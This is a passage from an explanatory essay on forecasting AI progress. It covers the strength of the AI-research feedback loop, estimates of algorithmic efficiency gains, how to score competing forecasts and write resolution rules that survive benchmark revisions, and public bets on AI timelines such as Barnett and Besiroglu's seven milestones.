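or about 9% per point. This is below 15%, and it gives a loop strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4× is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only the work people do, so the gain in total research effort should be smaller. On the other hand, 9% is an average over the period, and they expect that each new point now adds more than earlier ones did.

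The result changes a lot with the historical rate of algorithmic progress. The table below repeats the calculation for other rates and also for the case in which staff work makes up only a third of research effort:

| Past algorithmic progress | Loop strength if the 4× applies to all research effort | Loop strength if it applies to a third |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× a year | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3× a year | 0.56 | 0.19 |
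| 10× a year | 1.18 | 0.39 |

At Anson Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% estimate. The requirement falls because, if the same growth in research effort produced much faster progress in the past, extra effort from AI should also produce more progress.

But simply replacing 3× with 10× exaggerates the effect. If a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points, progress of 10× a year would add 15 points a year even with no increase in compute. The best index score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 11 points a year, and larger training runs produced part of that. So the 10× rate and the 6.5-point estimate can't both be right for this period.

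A higher rate of algorithmic progress implies a smaller response of capability to algorithms, because the two together must fit the observed rise in capability. Their effects on the loop therefore partly cancel. If training compute grew 4.1× a year, the response that fits is about 4.6 points if algorithmic progress was 3× a year and 3.1 points if it was 10×. The loop strengths are then 0.39 and 0.56, even when the 4× applies to all research effort. The higher rate still strengthens the loop, but by less than half, and the loop strength no longer exceeds 1.

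### How larger training runs and bottlenecks weaken the loop

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that part of the measured rate came from using the same algorithms in ever larger training runs. If so, that part would disappear if compute stopped growing. The first row of the table shows that if better algorithms would have delivered only 1.7× a year without larger runs, the loop is about half as strong as at 3×.

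The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version. Let A stand for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute, and suppose that

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 as well brings capability to 10,000. If capability works this way, automated researchers could make a string of discoveries that have little effect until someone builds larger clusters.

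But developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. They had little reason to look for methods that make ever better use of a fixed amount of compute. AI researchers working with fixed compute would have a reason to look for such methods and might find them, so the historical pattern doesn't prove that the loop must stall.

Progress could also speed up for a while and then stop. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost none. Total efficiency rises quickly but can at most double until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI will probably help most with work whose results are easy to check. These spurts could raise benchmark scores and speed up coding while doing less for other useful work.

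Another feedback loop involves the cost of running models. If AI finds cheaper ways to run models, a company can afford more AI research on the same chips, which could push the total past 1 even if the main loop is too weak to do so alone. The evidence so far suggests that this loop is weak too. In a METR test on the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work kept producing improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run, and speeding up a small, heavily optimised program may not be typical of AI research.

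### Naam's sceptical reading

The writer Ramez Naam argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself. The table above gives a similar figure. If past progress was 3× a year and staff work is a third of research effort, the loop strength is 0.19 and would have to be about five times stronger. Naam still expects very rapid progress and accepts that AI already helps researchers, but he doubts that this will lead to a sudden explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

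Naam's main evidence from inside a laboratory is OpenAI's record of its models' performance on real research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Their 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026 and was similar in July alone. On METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% time horizon of three hours. Naam converts index scores into time horizons and gets about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which is 44 times OpenAI's figure.

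Naam acknowledges that the tasks are different, so the factor of 44 doesn't measure how much benchmarks exaggerate. It is still good evidence that models need frequent help with real research. The lack of improvement by July is weaker evidence, because researchers may give better models harder tasks, which could keep the success rate flat even as the models become much more useful.

The strongest counterargument is that research can speed up long before AI works alone. METR made this point when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report, because it thought the report had overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's later findings at Anthropic fit the argument, since staff there said AI mostly helped as an assistant. A model that fails one short task in seven can still save a lot of time if a researcher quickly notices the failures.

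METR's findings don't refute Naam, though. AI could double the pace of research while the loop stays well below 1. Progress would then speed up once and need more staff or compute to accelerate further. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but says it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times during the assessment. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about an explosion and doubts the answer matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman at most things even without one.

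### What a threefold acceleration would require

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study that asked forecasters whether a larger acceleration would happen before 2029, with effective compute growing as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The study used the usual definition of effective compute and allowed an imagined team about three months to adapt the older algorithms to the larger scale. A hypothetical panel of experts would decide whether the models' performance matched by judging their economic value.

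The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", who had excellent records on general forecasting questions. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that a large acceleration was more likely in post-training than in the growth of physical compute.

METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI reached certain milestones. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, which would remove most of the disagreement. Participants would learn little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected such scores by 2027. The medians are only suggestive, because there were so few participants and some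 disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

The amount of algorithmic progress that would count as a threefold acceleration depends on the disputed historical rate. Suppose training compute grew 4× a year in the past and algorithms improved 3× a year. Effective compute then grew 12× a year. Fitting three years of that growth into one requires 12^3, or 1,728×. If training compute still grows 4× a year, algorithms have to supply the rest:

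12^3 / 4 = 432× a year

If algorithms improved 10× a year in the past, the same calculation gives 40^3 / 4, or 16,000× a year. The table adds the figures for a twofold acceleration:

| Past algorithmic progress | Past growth of effective compute | Algorithmic progress needed for a twofold acceleration | Algorithmic progress needed for a threefold acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 12× a year | 36× a year | 432× a year |
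| 10× a year | 40× a year | 400× a year | 16,000× a year |

These requirements are so high partly because algorithms must also make up for compute growth that isn't accelerating. If compute growth also tripled on a log scale, to 64× a year, a threefold acceleration would need algorithmic progress of only 27× or 1,000× a year.

The twofold column helps check METR's estimate for Anthropic. If index scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and Anthropic's training compute still grows 4× a year, a doubled pace implies algorithmic progress of 36× to 400× a year. Nobody has directly shown compute savings that large by training models with old and new methods. Anthropic may have achieved them, or its index may have been rising faster than effective compute, for instance because recent training concentrates on the kinds of tasks the index contains.

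Two forecasters could agree on the new rate and still disagree about whether progress had accelerated threefold. Suppose algorithms improved 1,000× in each of two consecutive years while training compute grew 4× a year. A forecaster who believes the historical rate was 3× would say yes, while one who believes it was 10× would say no.

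## Turning a disagreement into forecasts that can be scored

People who disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress can argue over past data for a long time without getting closer. They often learn more by forecasting the same future measurement, in five steps:

1. Find the parameter that drives the difference between their views.
2. Choose something observable that depends closely on that parameter.
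3. Have each person state a probability distribution for it, since a best guess alone can't show how sure they are.
4. Write down the rule that will decide the outcome.
5. Once the outcome is in, compare how much probability each person gave it.

### Finding the parameter that drives the difference

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and related trends. About two-thirds of the experts on the AI questions worked on AI or on existential risk in general. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, put the tournament's forecasts of algorithmic progress and spending into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates when transformative AI will arrive, and left the model's other inputs unchanged.

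| Input or result | Epoch AI's defaults | Tournament experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress per year | 1.6–4.5× | 1.4–1.7× | 1.2–1.6× |
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Growth in spending per year | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI in the model | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Chance by 2070 in the model | 76% | 65% | 53% |
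| Forecasters' own estimate of the chance by 2070 | – | 16% | 3.75% |

The ranges are only roughly comparable, because Epoch AI's are 80% intervals and the tournament's run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th. Hadshar's post also gives a second version of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, equivalent to 2.2–5.6× a year.

Changing three inputs moved the median by up to 29 years, but algorithmic progress accounts for only part of that. Hadshar found that growth in spending mattered most, followed closely by algorithmic progress, even though the gap in algorithmic progress is larger than the gap in spending growth when both are expressed in orders of magnitude a year. Finding out which parameter matters most therefore requires changing the inputs one at a time and rerunning the model.

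The last two rows of the table show a larger disagreement. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model still gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly (defining it as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%), their median answer was 3.75%. Even complete agreement on algorithmic progress would leave most of that gap. The superforecasters must reject something else in the model, such as its estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires or its assumption that enough compute will transform the economy.

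In the case of Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors forecast, whose median date was around 2050, the rate of algorithmic progress did explain most of the difference from later forecasts. Her 2020 report estimated the compute that transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then worked out when developers could afford it. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compares her assumptions with later figures from Epoch AI. Cotra had effective compute growing 3.6× a year, of which algorithmic progress supplied about 1.3×. The later figures are 10.7× and 3×. Correcting only the algorithmic part gives

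3.6 × 3 / 1.3 ≈ 8.3× a year

At constant rates, a rise of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at 3.6× a year, 13 years at 8.3× and just under 12 years at 10.7×. The single correction from 3.6× to 8.3× removes most of the difference, and Alexander concludes that it would have brought the forecast very close to current ones.

Cotra started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. She lengthened it because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for an AI system that nobody has built yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single values for uncertain inputs like this one. Using distributions instead would have put more probability on early dates. The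 model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

Alexander measures Cotra's error against current forecasts because there is no observed arrival date to compare her forecast with. His analysis explains why her forecast differs from the newer ones, but it can't prove that they are right.

### Choosing something to observe

Hadshar's figures for algorithmic progress came from a question about the factor by which training efficiency on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and of 2030. One team extrapolated the earlier 44× gain over seven years to 382× by 2024 and 9,768× by 2030.

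Some forecasters gave much lower answers for reasons that had little to do with AI progress in general. They noted that nobody seemed to be submitting results to OpenAI's public table of efficient classifiers, or that researchers had turned to very large models and might not bother to make image classifiers more efficient. A forecaster could therefore expect rapid progress in language models and still give a low answer. Part of the apparent disagreement with Epoch AI may come from this choice of question.

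A broad question can be hard to score because its answer depends on judgement. METR (2025) left its question about a threefold acceleration to a hypothetical panel, so nobody can score the forecasts without agreeing on what that panel would decide. The best observable is usually a number that someone will publish anyway and that would differ clearly depending on which view is right.

Scher's forecast of catch-up progress comes close to this. To make his estimate of about 20× a year testable, he picked a model on the frontier of compute efficiency, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. It came out on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. He then forecast the least training compute used for any model that scored at least 65 by 29 September 2026. The deadline was exactly a year after the model's release, so dividing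 3.8 × 10^24 by that minimum gives an annual rate.

### The forecasts of Scher and Shah

Scher offered to bet on his forecast. Shah didn't think a bet was worth the time it would take to arrange and settle, but he gave his own numbers for the same question:

| | Scher | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 80% interval | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 |
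| Central estimate as a yearly fall | 20× | 12.7× |
| Interval as a yearly fall | 2× to 200× | 3.8× to 63× |

Shah's and Scher's central estimates differ by a factor of only 1.6, and Shah's whole interval lies inside Scher's. Scher had thought Shah expected much slower progress, but after seeing the numbers he called the two forecasts quite similar. He also considered a fall of 12.7× quite likely himself.

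The forecasts don't test their remaining disagreement, which is about what the number means. Shah can forecast a 12.7-fold fall in the measured quantity and still believe that the total cost of an ability falls more slowly. Testing that belief would require another question, such as one that also counts the cost of running the model.

Shah also relied on Scher for much of the set-up. He took the data at face value, and he assumed that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was a reasonable starting point and that the index would behave predictably for a year. His forecast is therefore not fully independent of Scher's, which explains some of their agreement. He still thought people should use the forecast to judge his track record.

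### Scoring the outcome

A simple way to score the two forecasts is to turn each into a probability curve and compare the heights of the curves at the actual outcome. The ratio of the heights, called the likelihood ratio, measures how far an observer should shift their trust from one forecast to the other.

Since both people think in multiples, a log-normal curve is a natural choice. On this curve the logarithm of compute follows the familiar bell shape. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the centre, so

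standard deviation = (log10(top of interval) − log10(bottom of interval)) / 2.56

This gives 0.78 orders of magnitude for Scher and 0.48 for Shah. The height of a curve at a given outcome is

z = (log10(outcome) − centre) / standard deviation

height = e^(−z²/2) / (2.51 × standard deviation)

For an outcome of 10^22 FLOP, z is −1.64 for Scher and −2.91 for Shah. The heights are 0.134 and 0.012, so the outcome favours Scher by about 11 to 1. The same calculation for other outcomes gives:

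| Least compute to reach 65 | Yearly fall | Forecast favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 380× | Scher, 11 to 1 |
| 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 127× | Scher, 2.2 to 1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 38× | Shah, 1.3 to 1 |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 12.7× | Shah, 1.7 to 1 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.8× | Shah, 1.1 to 1 |

Shah scores better than Scher for any result between about 7 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but never by more than 1.7 to 1. His curve is narrower, so it is somewhat higher than Scher's in the middle and much lower at the edges. He would therefore lose by a much larger ratio if the result fell far outside that range.

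A year without any progress would also have favoured Scher, even though he expected faster progress than Shah did. The outcome can't be higher than 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had already reached the score with that much compute. Scher's curve puts about 5% of its probability above this figure and Shah's about 0.6%, so the result would have favoured Scher by roughly 8 to 1 if nobody had beaten the model.

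The shape of the curve matters most for extreme outcomes. Shah's central estimate is slightly above the middle of his interval on a log scale, so a symmetric curve can't match all three of his numbers. The table uses a curve fitted to his interval and centred on 2.4 × 10^23. With a curve of the same width centred on his stated 3 × 10^23, an outcome of 10^22 favours Scher by 19 to 1 instead of 11 to 1. The tournament avoided much of this ambiguity by asking for five percentiles (the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th).

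A single question was unlikely to show which of these two forecasts was better. If Shah's curve were exactly right, an average outcome would favour him by only about 1.2 to 1. Likelihood ratios from independent questions multiply, so he would need about a dozen questions like this one to reach 10 to 1. If Scher's curve were right, Scher would need about six. Questions about different thresholds on the same index wouldn't be independent, just as the slopes in Scher's analysis weren't.

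The same question could easily have settled a larger disagreement. Suppose a third person had forecast 3× a year, with an 80% interval from 1.5× to 6×. An outcome at Scher's central estimate would favour Scher's forecast over that person's by about 140 to 1. Exchanging distributions before designing an elaborate test is therefore worthwhile, because they may show that there is little to test.

### How new versions of the index broke the rule

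Nobody seems to have published a resolution of the Scher and Shah forecasts. The rule as written doesn't resolve them, because it requires a score of 65 without specifying which version of the index to use.

MIRI published Scher's estimate on 24 December 2025, when the index was at version 3.0. That version ended the same month, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 4.0 followed in January 2026 with harder tests, and VentureBeat reported that top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, although the models had not become worse. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1, on which the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63. Top models were still below 65 in September.

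On the deadline, no model qualified under the current version, not even DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had passed the threshold a year earlier. Someone who read the rule literally might wrongly conclude that algorithmic progress had reversed.

Converting the old threshold with a fixed ratio wouldn't solve the problem, because the tests changed. By the deadline, only three of version 3.0's ten tests remained in the index (Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode and a test of long documents), and together they made up a quarter of the score. Version 5.0 removed those three in October, although it uses a selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Newer versions give much more weight to long tasks in which the model works with tools and files. A small model that matches an older one on the original ten tests may fall well short of it on these tasks.

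The forecasts could still be resolved in two ways, which might give different answers. The first is to run the version 3.0 tests on efficient models released in 2026, which stays closest to what both people saw when they made their forecasts. But Artificial Analysis has retired several of these tests and replaced some of the AI models that grade answers, so someone would have to reconstruct the old set-up and pay for the runs.

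The other way is to replace the score of 65 with a comparison. The question would then be: what is the least compute that went into any model that does at least as well as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the version of the index in use at the deadline? Answering it takes only current scores, if Artificial Analysis has tested the relevant models. This may also be closer to Scher's purpose, since he had expected the index's content to change. But it measures different abilities from those Shah had in mind when he assumed that the index would behave regularly.

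Naming version 3.0 in the rule would have prevented the confusion about what 65 meant. It wouldn't have supplied scores for new models once Artificial Analysis had moved on, so the rule also needed a fallback. A version that covers both might read:

*Consider models released by 29 September 2026 whose training compute Epoch AI's database labels "confident" or "likely" on that date. The outcome is the lowest compute among those that score at least 65.0, without rounding, on version 3.0 of the index. If Artificial Analysis no longer publishes version 3.0 scores for new models, use those that score at least as high as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the version in force on that date.*

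Forecasters should save the scores and compute estimates they start from, because both can change later. Artificial Analysis found that scores rose slightly in its August update because the grading had become more reliable. A model near a threshold could therefore cross it without changing. Sebastian Raschka, who shows index scores in an online gallery, stores the date of each download and checks the index version before updating a score. If a download fails, his program keeps the old snapshot instead of mixing old and new results.

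Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now charts change over time with a separate Progress Index, which uses a statistical model to estimate general capability from many evaluations. It also uses this index to set its thresholds for tracking the falling cost of a task. The Progress Index is the more natural choice for a new forecast of this kind, though the rule should still specify the index version (currently 1) and what happens if Artificial Analysis revises past scores.

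### Grading a scenario by its pace

Some disagreements are about a whole series of dated events. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a well-known example. It describes how automated AI research could make capabilities rise very rapidly, and makes some near-term predictions that people can already check.

*AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September, and calls the prediction remarkably close.

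The verdict is less favourable when one grades the forecast by pace, which is the more useful measure in a dispute about speed:

share of predicted pace = actual gain / predicted gain over the same period

Suppose the best score was 70% when the scenario came out. The forecast of 85% by August then required a gain of 15 points. The actual score was 80%, a gain of 10 points, so progress ran at two-thirds of the predicted pace. If the starting score had been 60%, the same August result would have been four-fifths of the predicted pace. Because the pace implied by a five-point miss depends on the starting score, a grader has to fix that score and the dates in advance.

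If progress continues at two-thirds of the speed a scenario predicts, events the scenario places two years after publication would happen after three. This assumes that the scenario's pace is wrong by the same proportion throughout. In *AI 2027*, progress speeds up once AI systems take over more of the research, so a shortfall in 2025 doesn't show whether the later acceleration will happen. An average across several measures also depends on which ones it includes, because benchmark scores flatten as they approach 100%, while training compute and revenue have no such ceiling.

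### What forecasting panels got wrong

The 2022 tournament also provides some early results on how well panels forecast the inputs to AI progress. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training experiment by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that a large training run cost $60 million in 2023. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was $60 million, which implied no growth beyond the 2023 level.

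The written reasons help explain the low forecasts. One team argued that training text for language models was running short, which would lead to smaller models and less compute in the near term. It thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. GPT-4 came out less than five months after the tournament closed, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about 36 times as much training compute as Chinchilla. Other forecasters thought the cost of the largest runs had stalled at around $10 million, or that companies would soon become less willing to spend.

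These are mistakes about spending and scale rather than about algorithms. They still matter for disputes over algorithmic progress, because someone who expects little growth in compute must expect much faster algorithmic progress to forecast the same capabilities. A panel may score badly on a capability question because it misjudged budgets, even if its view of algorithms was reasonable. Asking about budgets and algorithms separately makes it possible to identify which view was wrong.

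Scoring forecasters requires many questions, which regular surveys can supply. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest jointly analyzed a 2025 survey in which people forecast a year of AI progress, and the survey has a 2026 edition. Questions from one year are far from independent, since a single advance such as reasoning models can push many results in the same direction, so several years of surveys would be better evidence of skill than many questions from one year.

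Individual forecasters can also get evidence about their predictions before the questions resolve. About a month after making her January 2026 predictions, Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that those on software engineering already looked much too conservative. Such evidence is a good reason to revise a forecast, but scoring requires keeping both the original and the revision on record with their dates, because someone forecasting in February could use results that nobody had seen in January.

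## Writing, pricing and settling a bet on the speed of progress

Someone who bets on a forecast risks money as well as reputation, and needs an opponent who accepts the same rule for deciding the outcome. That opponent has a reason to look for loopholes before agreeing, so a bet can produce better wording than either person would have written alone. But bets take time to negotiate and may tie up money for years, and most reduce both sides' probability distributions to a single yes or no.

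### Turning two probabilities into odds

When two people give an event different probabilities, any price between the two offers both of them an expected profit by their own estimates. For the person who bets on yes:

price = stake on yes / total stakes

expected profit = total stakes × (own probability − price)

The person who bets on no has an expected profit of total stakes × (price − their own probability of yes). A price halfway between the two bettors' probabilities gives both the same expected profit.

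The forecasts that Scher and Shah made for September 2026 can serve as an example, although the two never bet. On curves fitted to their intervals, Scher gave about a 36% chance that some model would reach a score of 65 with less than 10^23 FLOP, and Shah gave about 21%. The halfway price is 28.5%. With $1,000 at stake in total, Scher would put up $285 and Shah $715:

Scher's expected profit = 0.36 × $715 − 0.64 × $285 = $75

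Shah's expected profit = 0.79 × $285 − 0.21 × $715 = $75

The same formula gives the price of a published bet from its stakes. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US real GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at some point before the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on yes, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 on no, so the price of yes is 60 / 300, or 20%. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, a price of about 17%.

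The price of a bet suggests that one side's probability is higher than the price implies and the other's is lower, but it doesn't show by how much. Bettors who want others to learn from the outcome should also publish their own probabilities.

### Why people turn down bets they expect to win

Shah declined Scher's offer because the bet wasn't worth his time. He would have wanted to find out how Artificial Analysis computes its index before betting, and somebody would later have had to settle the bet. He thought the expected profit would justify the effort only if one of them staked seven figures, or perhaps six if they disagreed enough. In the example above, the total stakes would have to be about $133,000 for each of them to expect a profit of even $10,000.

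Shah thought it more reasonable to ask people what they believe than to ask them to bet, and Scher agreed that he should probably have asked for a forecast instead. Giving a forecast took Shah little time, but it also let him skip checking the index. If they had negotiated seriously over money, they might have noticed the missing index version that later made the rule unworkable.

Long bets can also tie up the stake for years. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, April 2022) offered a bet that would run until 2030, in which the other side risked $1,500 to win $500. If the other side had to set the $1,500 aside, even someone certain of winning would earn only 3.8% a year. Invested at 5%, the same money would grow to about $2,180, more than the $2,000 the winner would collect. Such a bet may attract few takers even if many people think they would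 win.

The GDP bet avoids this problem by requiring no deposit. Each side keeps its money until the bet is settled, and the stakes rise with consumer prices. The bettors therefore have to trust one another's word for more than seven years.

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe have a further reason to decline a bet, since they would have little use for winnings paid afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan therefore paid Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, at the start of their bet. If the world is still here on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky repays Caplan the money plus Caplan's winnings. This is in effect a loan, so it appeals only to someone who can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

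### Johnson's offer to the authors of *AI 2027*

The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* assumed that software had recently improved about as fast as training compute had grown, or 4.6× a year. This was the model's slowest case, since automated research and other effects could only make progress faster. Peter Johnson, a critic of the forecast, considered even this rate indefensible as a long-term trend and offered to bet against it.

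He bet that nobody would release a model that matched or beat the general performance of his baseline, Chinchilla (March 2022), while cutting training compute by the equivalent of 3.5× a year. At the start of the bet, he would lose his whole stake if someone demonstrated a 60× gain. He would not come out ahead until about April 2026, when the threshold would have risen to 150× (3.5^4).

The model's slowest case implied larger gains than these. Johnson first calculated a gain of 143× for the time of the offer, then accepted a correction from one of the forecast's authors that lowered it to about 114×. The implied gain would reach about 450× (4.6^4) by April 2026. Johnson argued that anyone who believed the model should therefore expect to win the bet easily.

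Nobody seems to have accepted the bet. One author answered that the model's slowest case was "obviously not my actual 0th percentile", because every model is a simplification. He agreed that the model should ideally include uncertainty about how much progress comes from software, but said that the team had limited time and that including it wouldn't have changed the main conclusions. Johnson replied that either the model's range did not represent a reasonable range of beliefs, or the bet was fair.

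Johnson had found a weakness, since a forecast that allows no chance of slower progress is overconfident. But people could consistently decline the bet, because nobody claimed to hold the belief he was betting against. He could have asked the authors how likely they thought it was that someone would demonstrate a 150× gain by April 2026. If they had said 40%, he would have had a price to bet at. If they had said 10%, he would have learned that the disagreement was mostly about how they had presented the model.

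It was also unclear what would count as a demonstration. Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a 150-fold saving would leave 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Training a model with only one billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes more than that, about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Somebody would therefore have to match Chinchilla with a very small model trained on fairly little text. Developers have little commercial reason to try this, since they usually train small models on far more text. Johnson could have won because nobody tried, even if the methods existed.

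A commenter proposed testing the claim on programming and other long tasks, which would count recent gains from reinforcement learning. He suggested that, by that standard, comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 had perhaps already settled a similar bet, since DeepSeek-V3 was clearly better and took about a sixth of the compute. Johnson objected that a rate of 3.5× a year would have required a ninefold saving over the 21 months between the two models. He added that GPT-4 was a poor baseline because it was inefficient for its compute, and that many people suspected DeepSeek-V3 had benefited from undisclosed distillation. The commenter answered that DeepSeek-V3 was much better than GPT-4, so a comparison at equal performance would show a larger saving.

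A reply to Johnson's offer made a more basic objection, that the cost of matching an old model would understate software progress because much of that progress comes from better performance at the same or larger budgets. The forecast depended on progress at the frontier, while the offer measured catch-up to a level that leading developers had passed years earlier.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

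Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought a post was far too pessimistic in putting the chance of extremely dangerous AI systems within three to seven years above 30%. In response, they bet that no more than one of seven milestones would come true by a deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and offered to risk $1 for every $3 staked by the other side for a deadline of 1 January 2030. Besiroglu later co-wrote two of the main studies of algorithmic progress, one on image classifiers and one on language models.

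Barnett went back over the milestones later and thought he had misjudged almost all of them:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on each of the 57 subjects in MMLU | The trend pointed above 90% within a few years; guessing alone scores 25% |
| A training run of over 10^30 FLOP, or on hardware worth $1 billion | Compute would get there in time if it kept growing at the usual pace |
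| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold is probably easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that handles a dishwasher reliably at close to human speed | He still thought they were right about this one |
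| Tesla's self-driving system making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most drivers cover more than that in a lifetime |

The phrase "no more than one" made the bet riskier than it looked. Suppose each milestone had a 25% chance and the seven were independent. The chance that at most one comes true is

0.75^7 + 7 × 0.25 × 0.75^6 ≈ 0.44

So they would have been more likely to lose than to win at even odds, although each milestone was unlikely on its own. If the milestones had all come true together or not at all, the chance of winning would have been 75%. The real figure depends on how strongly general AI progress drives all seven, so anyone who prices such a bet has to estimate the strength of that shared influence as well as the chance of each milestone.

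Two people took the bets. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 deadline. A third person thought he had accepted by leaving a comment, but Barnett counted only bets that he himself had confirmed.

The 2030 odds favored Barnett and Besiroglu if they had more than a 25% chance of winning, so they could offer the bet while expecting to lose it, as Barnett said he did. Commenters pointed out that someone could agree with the original post and still refuse the bet. The post claimed a probability of just over 30% for something more extreme, while a taker needed to be more than 75% confident that at least two milestones would be reached. A lack of takers would therefore have been poor evidence against short timelines.

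Within three months, Google's Minerva scored about 50% on MATH. Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, exactly the break-even points at the odds he had taken. His main lesson at that point was about the test rather than AI, because he had looked through the MATH problems for the first time and found many surprisingly easy.

By November 2022 he expected to lose the 2026 bet. In a comment on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he explained that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't noticed existing trends already pointed to a loss unless progress slowed a lot.

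Barnett conceded and paid on 16 March 2023, before the bet's deadline, and Besiroglu did the same in December. Barnett didn't think he had strictly lost yet, but he expected that any win would come from a technicality, which wouldn't be interesting.

The terms left plenty of room for disputes over technicalities. The MMLU condition required more than 80% in every subject, but some commenters thought GPT-4 had already met it with an average of 86.4%. Commenters also disagreed about whether a $1 billion supercomputer would count if a company used it to train several models. The rules excluded any result where the test questions had appeared in the training data, and researchers later found signs that this had happened with MATH. Because both men had conceded, nobody had to rule on these points in January 2026.

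The loss led Barnett to move his median date for AI that scores very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He still expected regulation, war or other setbacks to delay that transformation. One commenter wanted him to adopt the original post's timeline of three to seven years. That doesn't follow from the bet, because AI could reach all the milestones long before it transforms the world.

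### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how AI will take off. Christiano expects AI to change the economy increasingly fast over several years before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky expects a much more abrupt change. In late 2021 they looked for a prediction that could test this, and chose whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students. They staked credibility rather than money. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to do so at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

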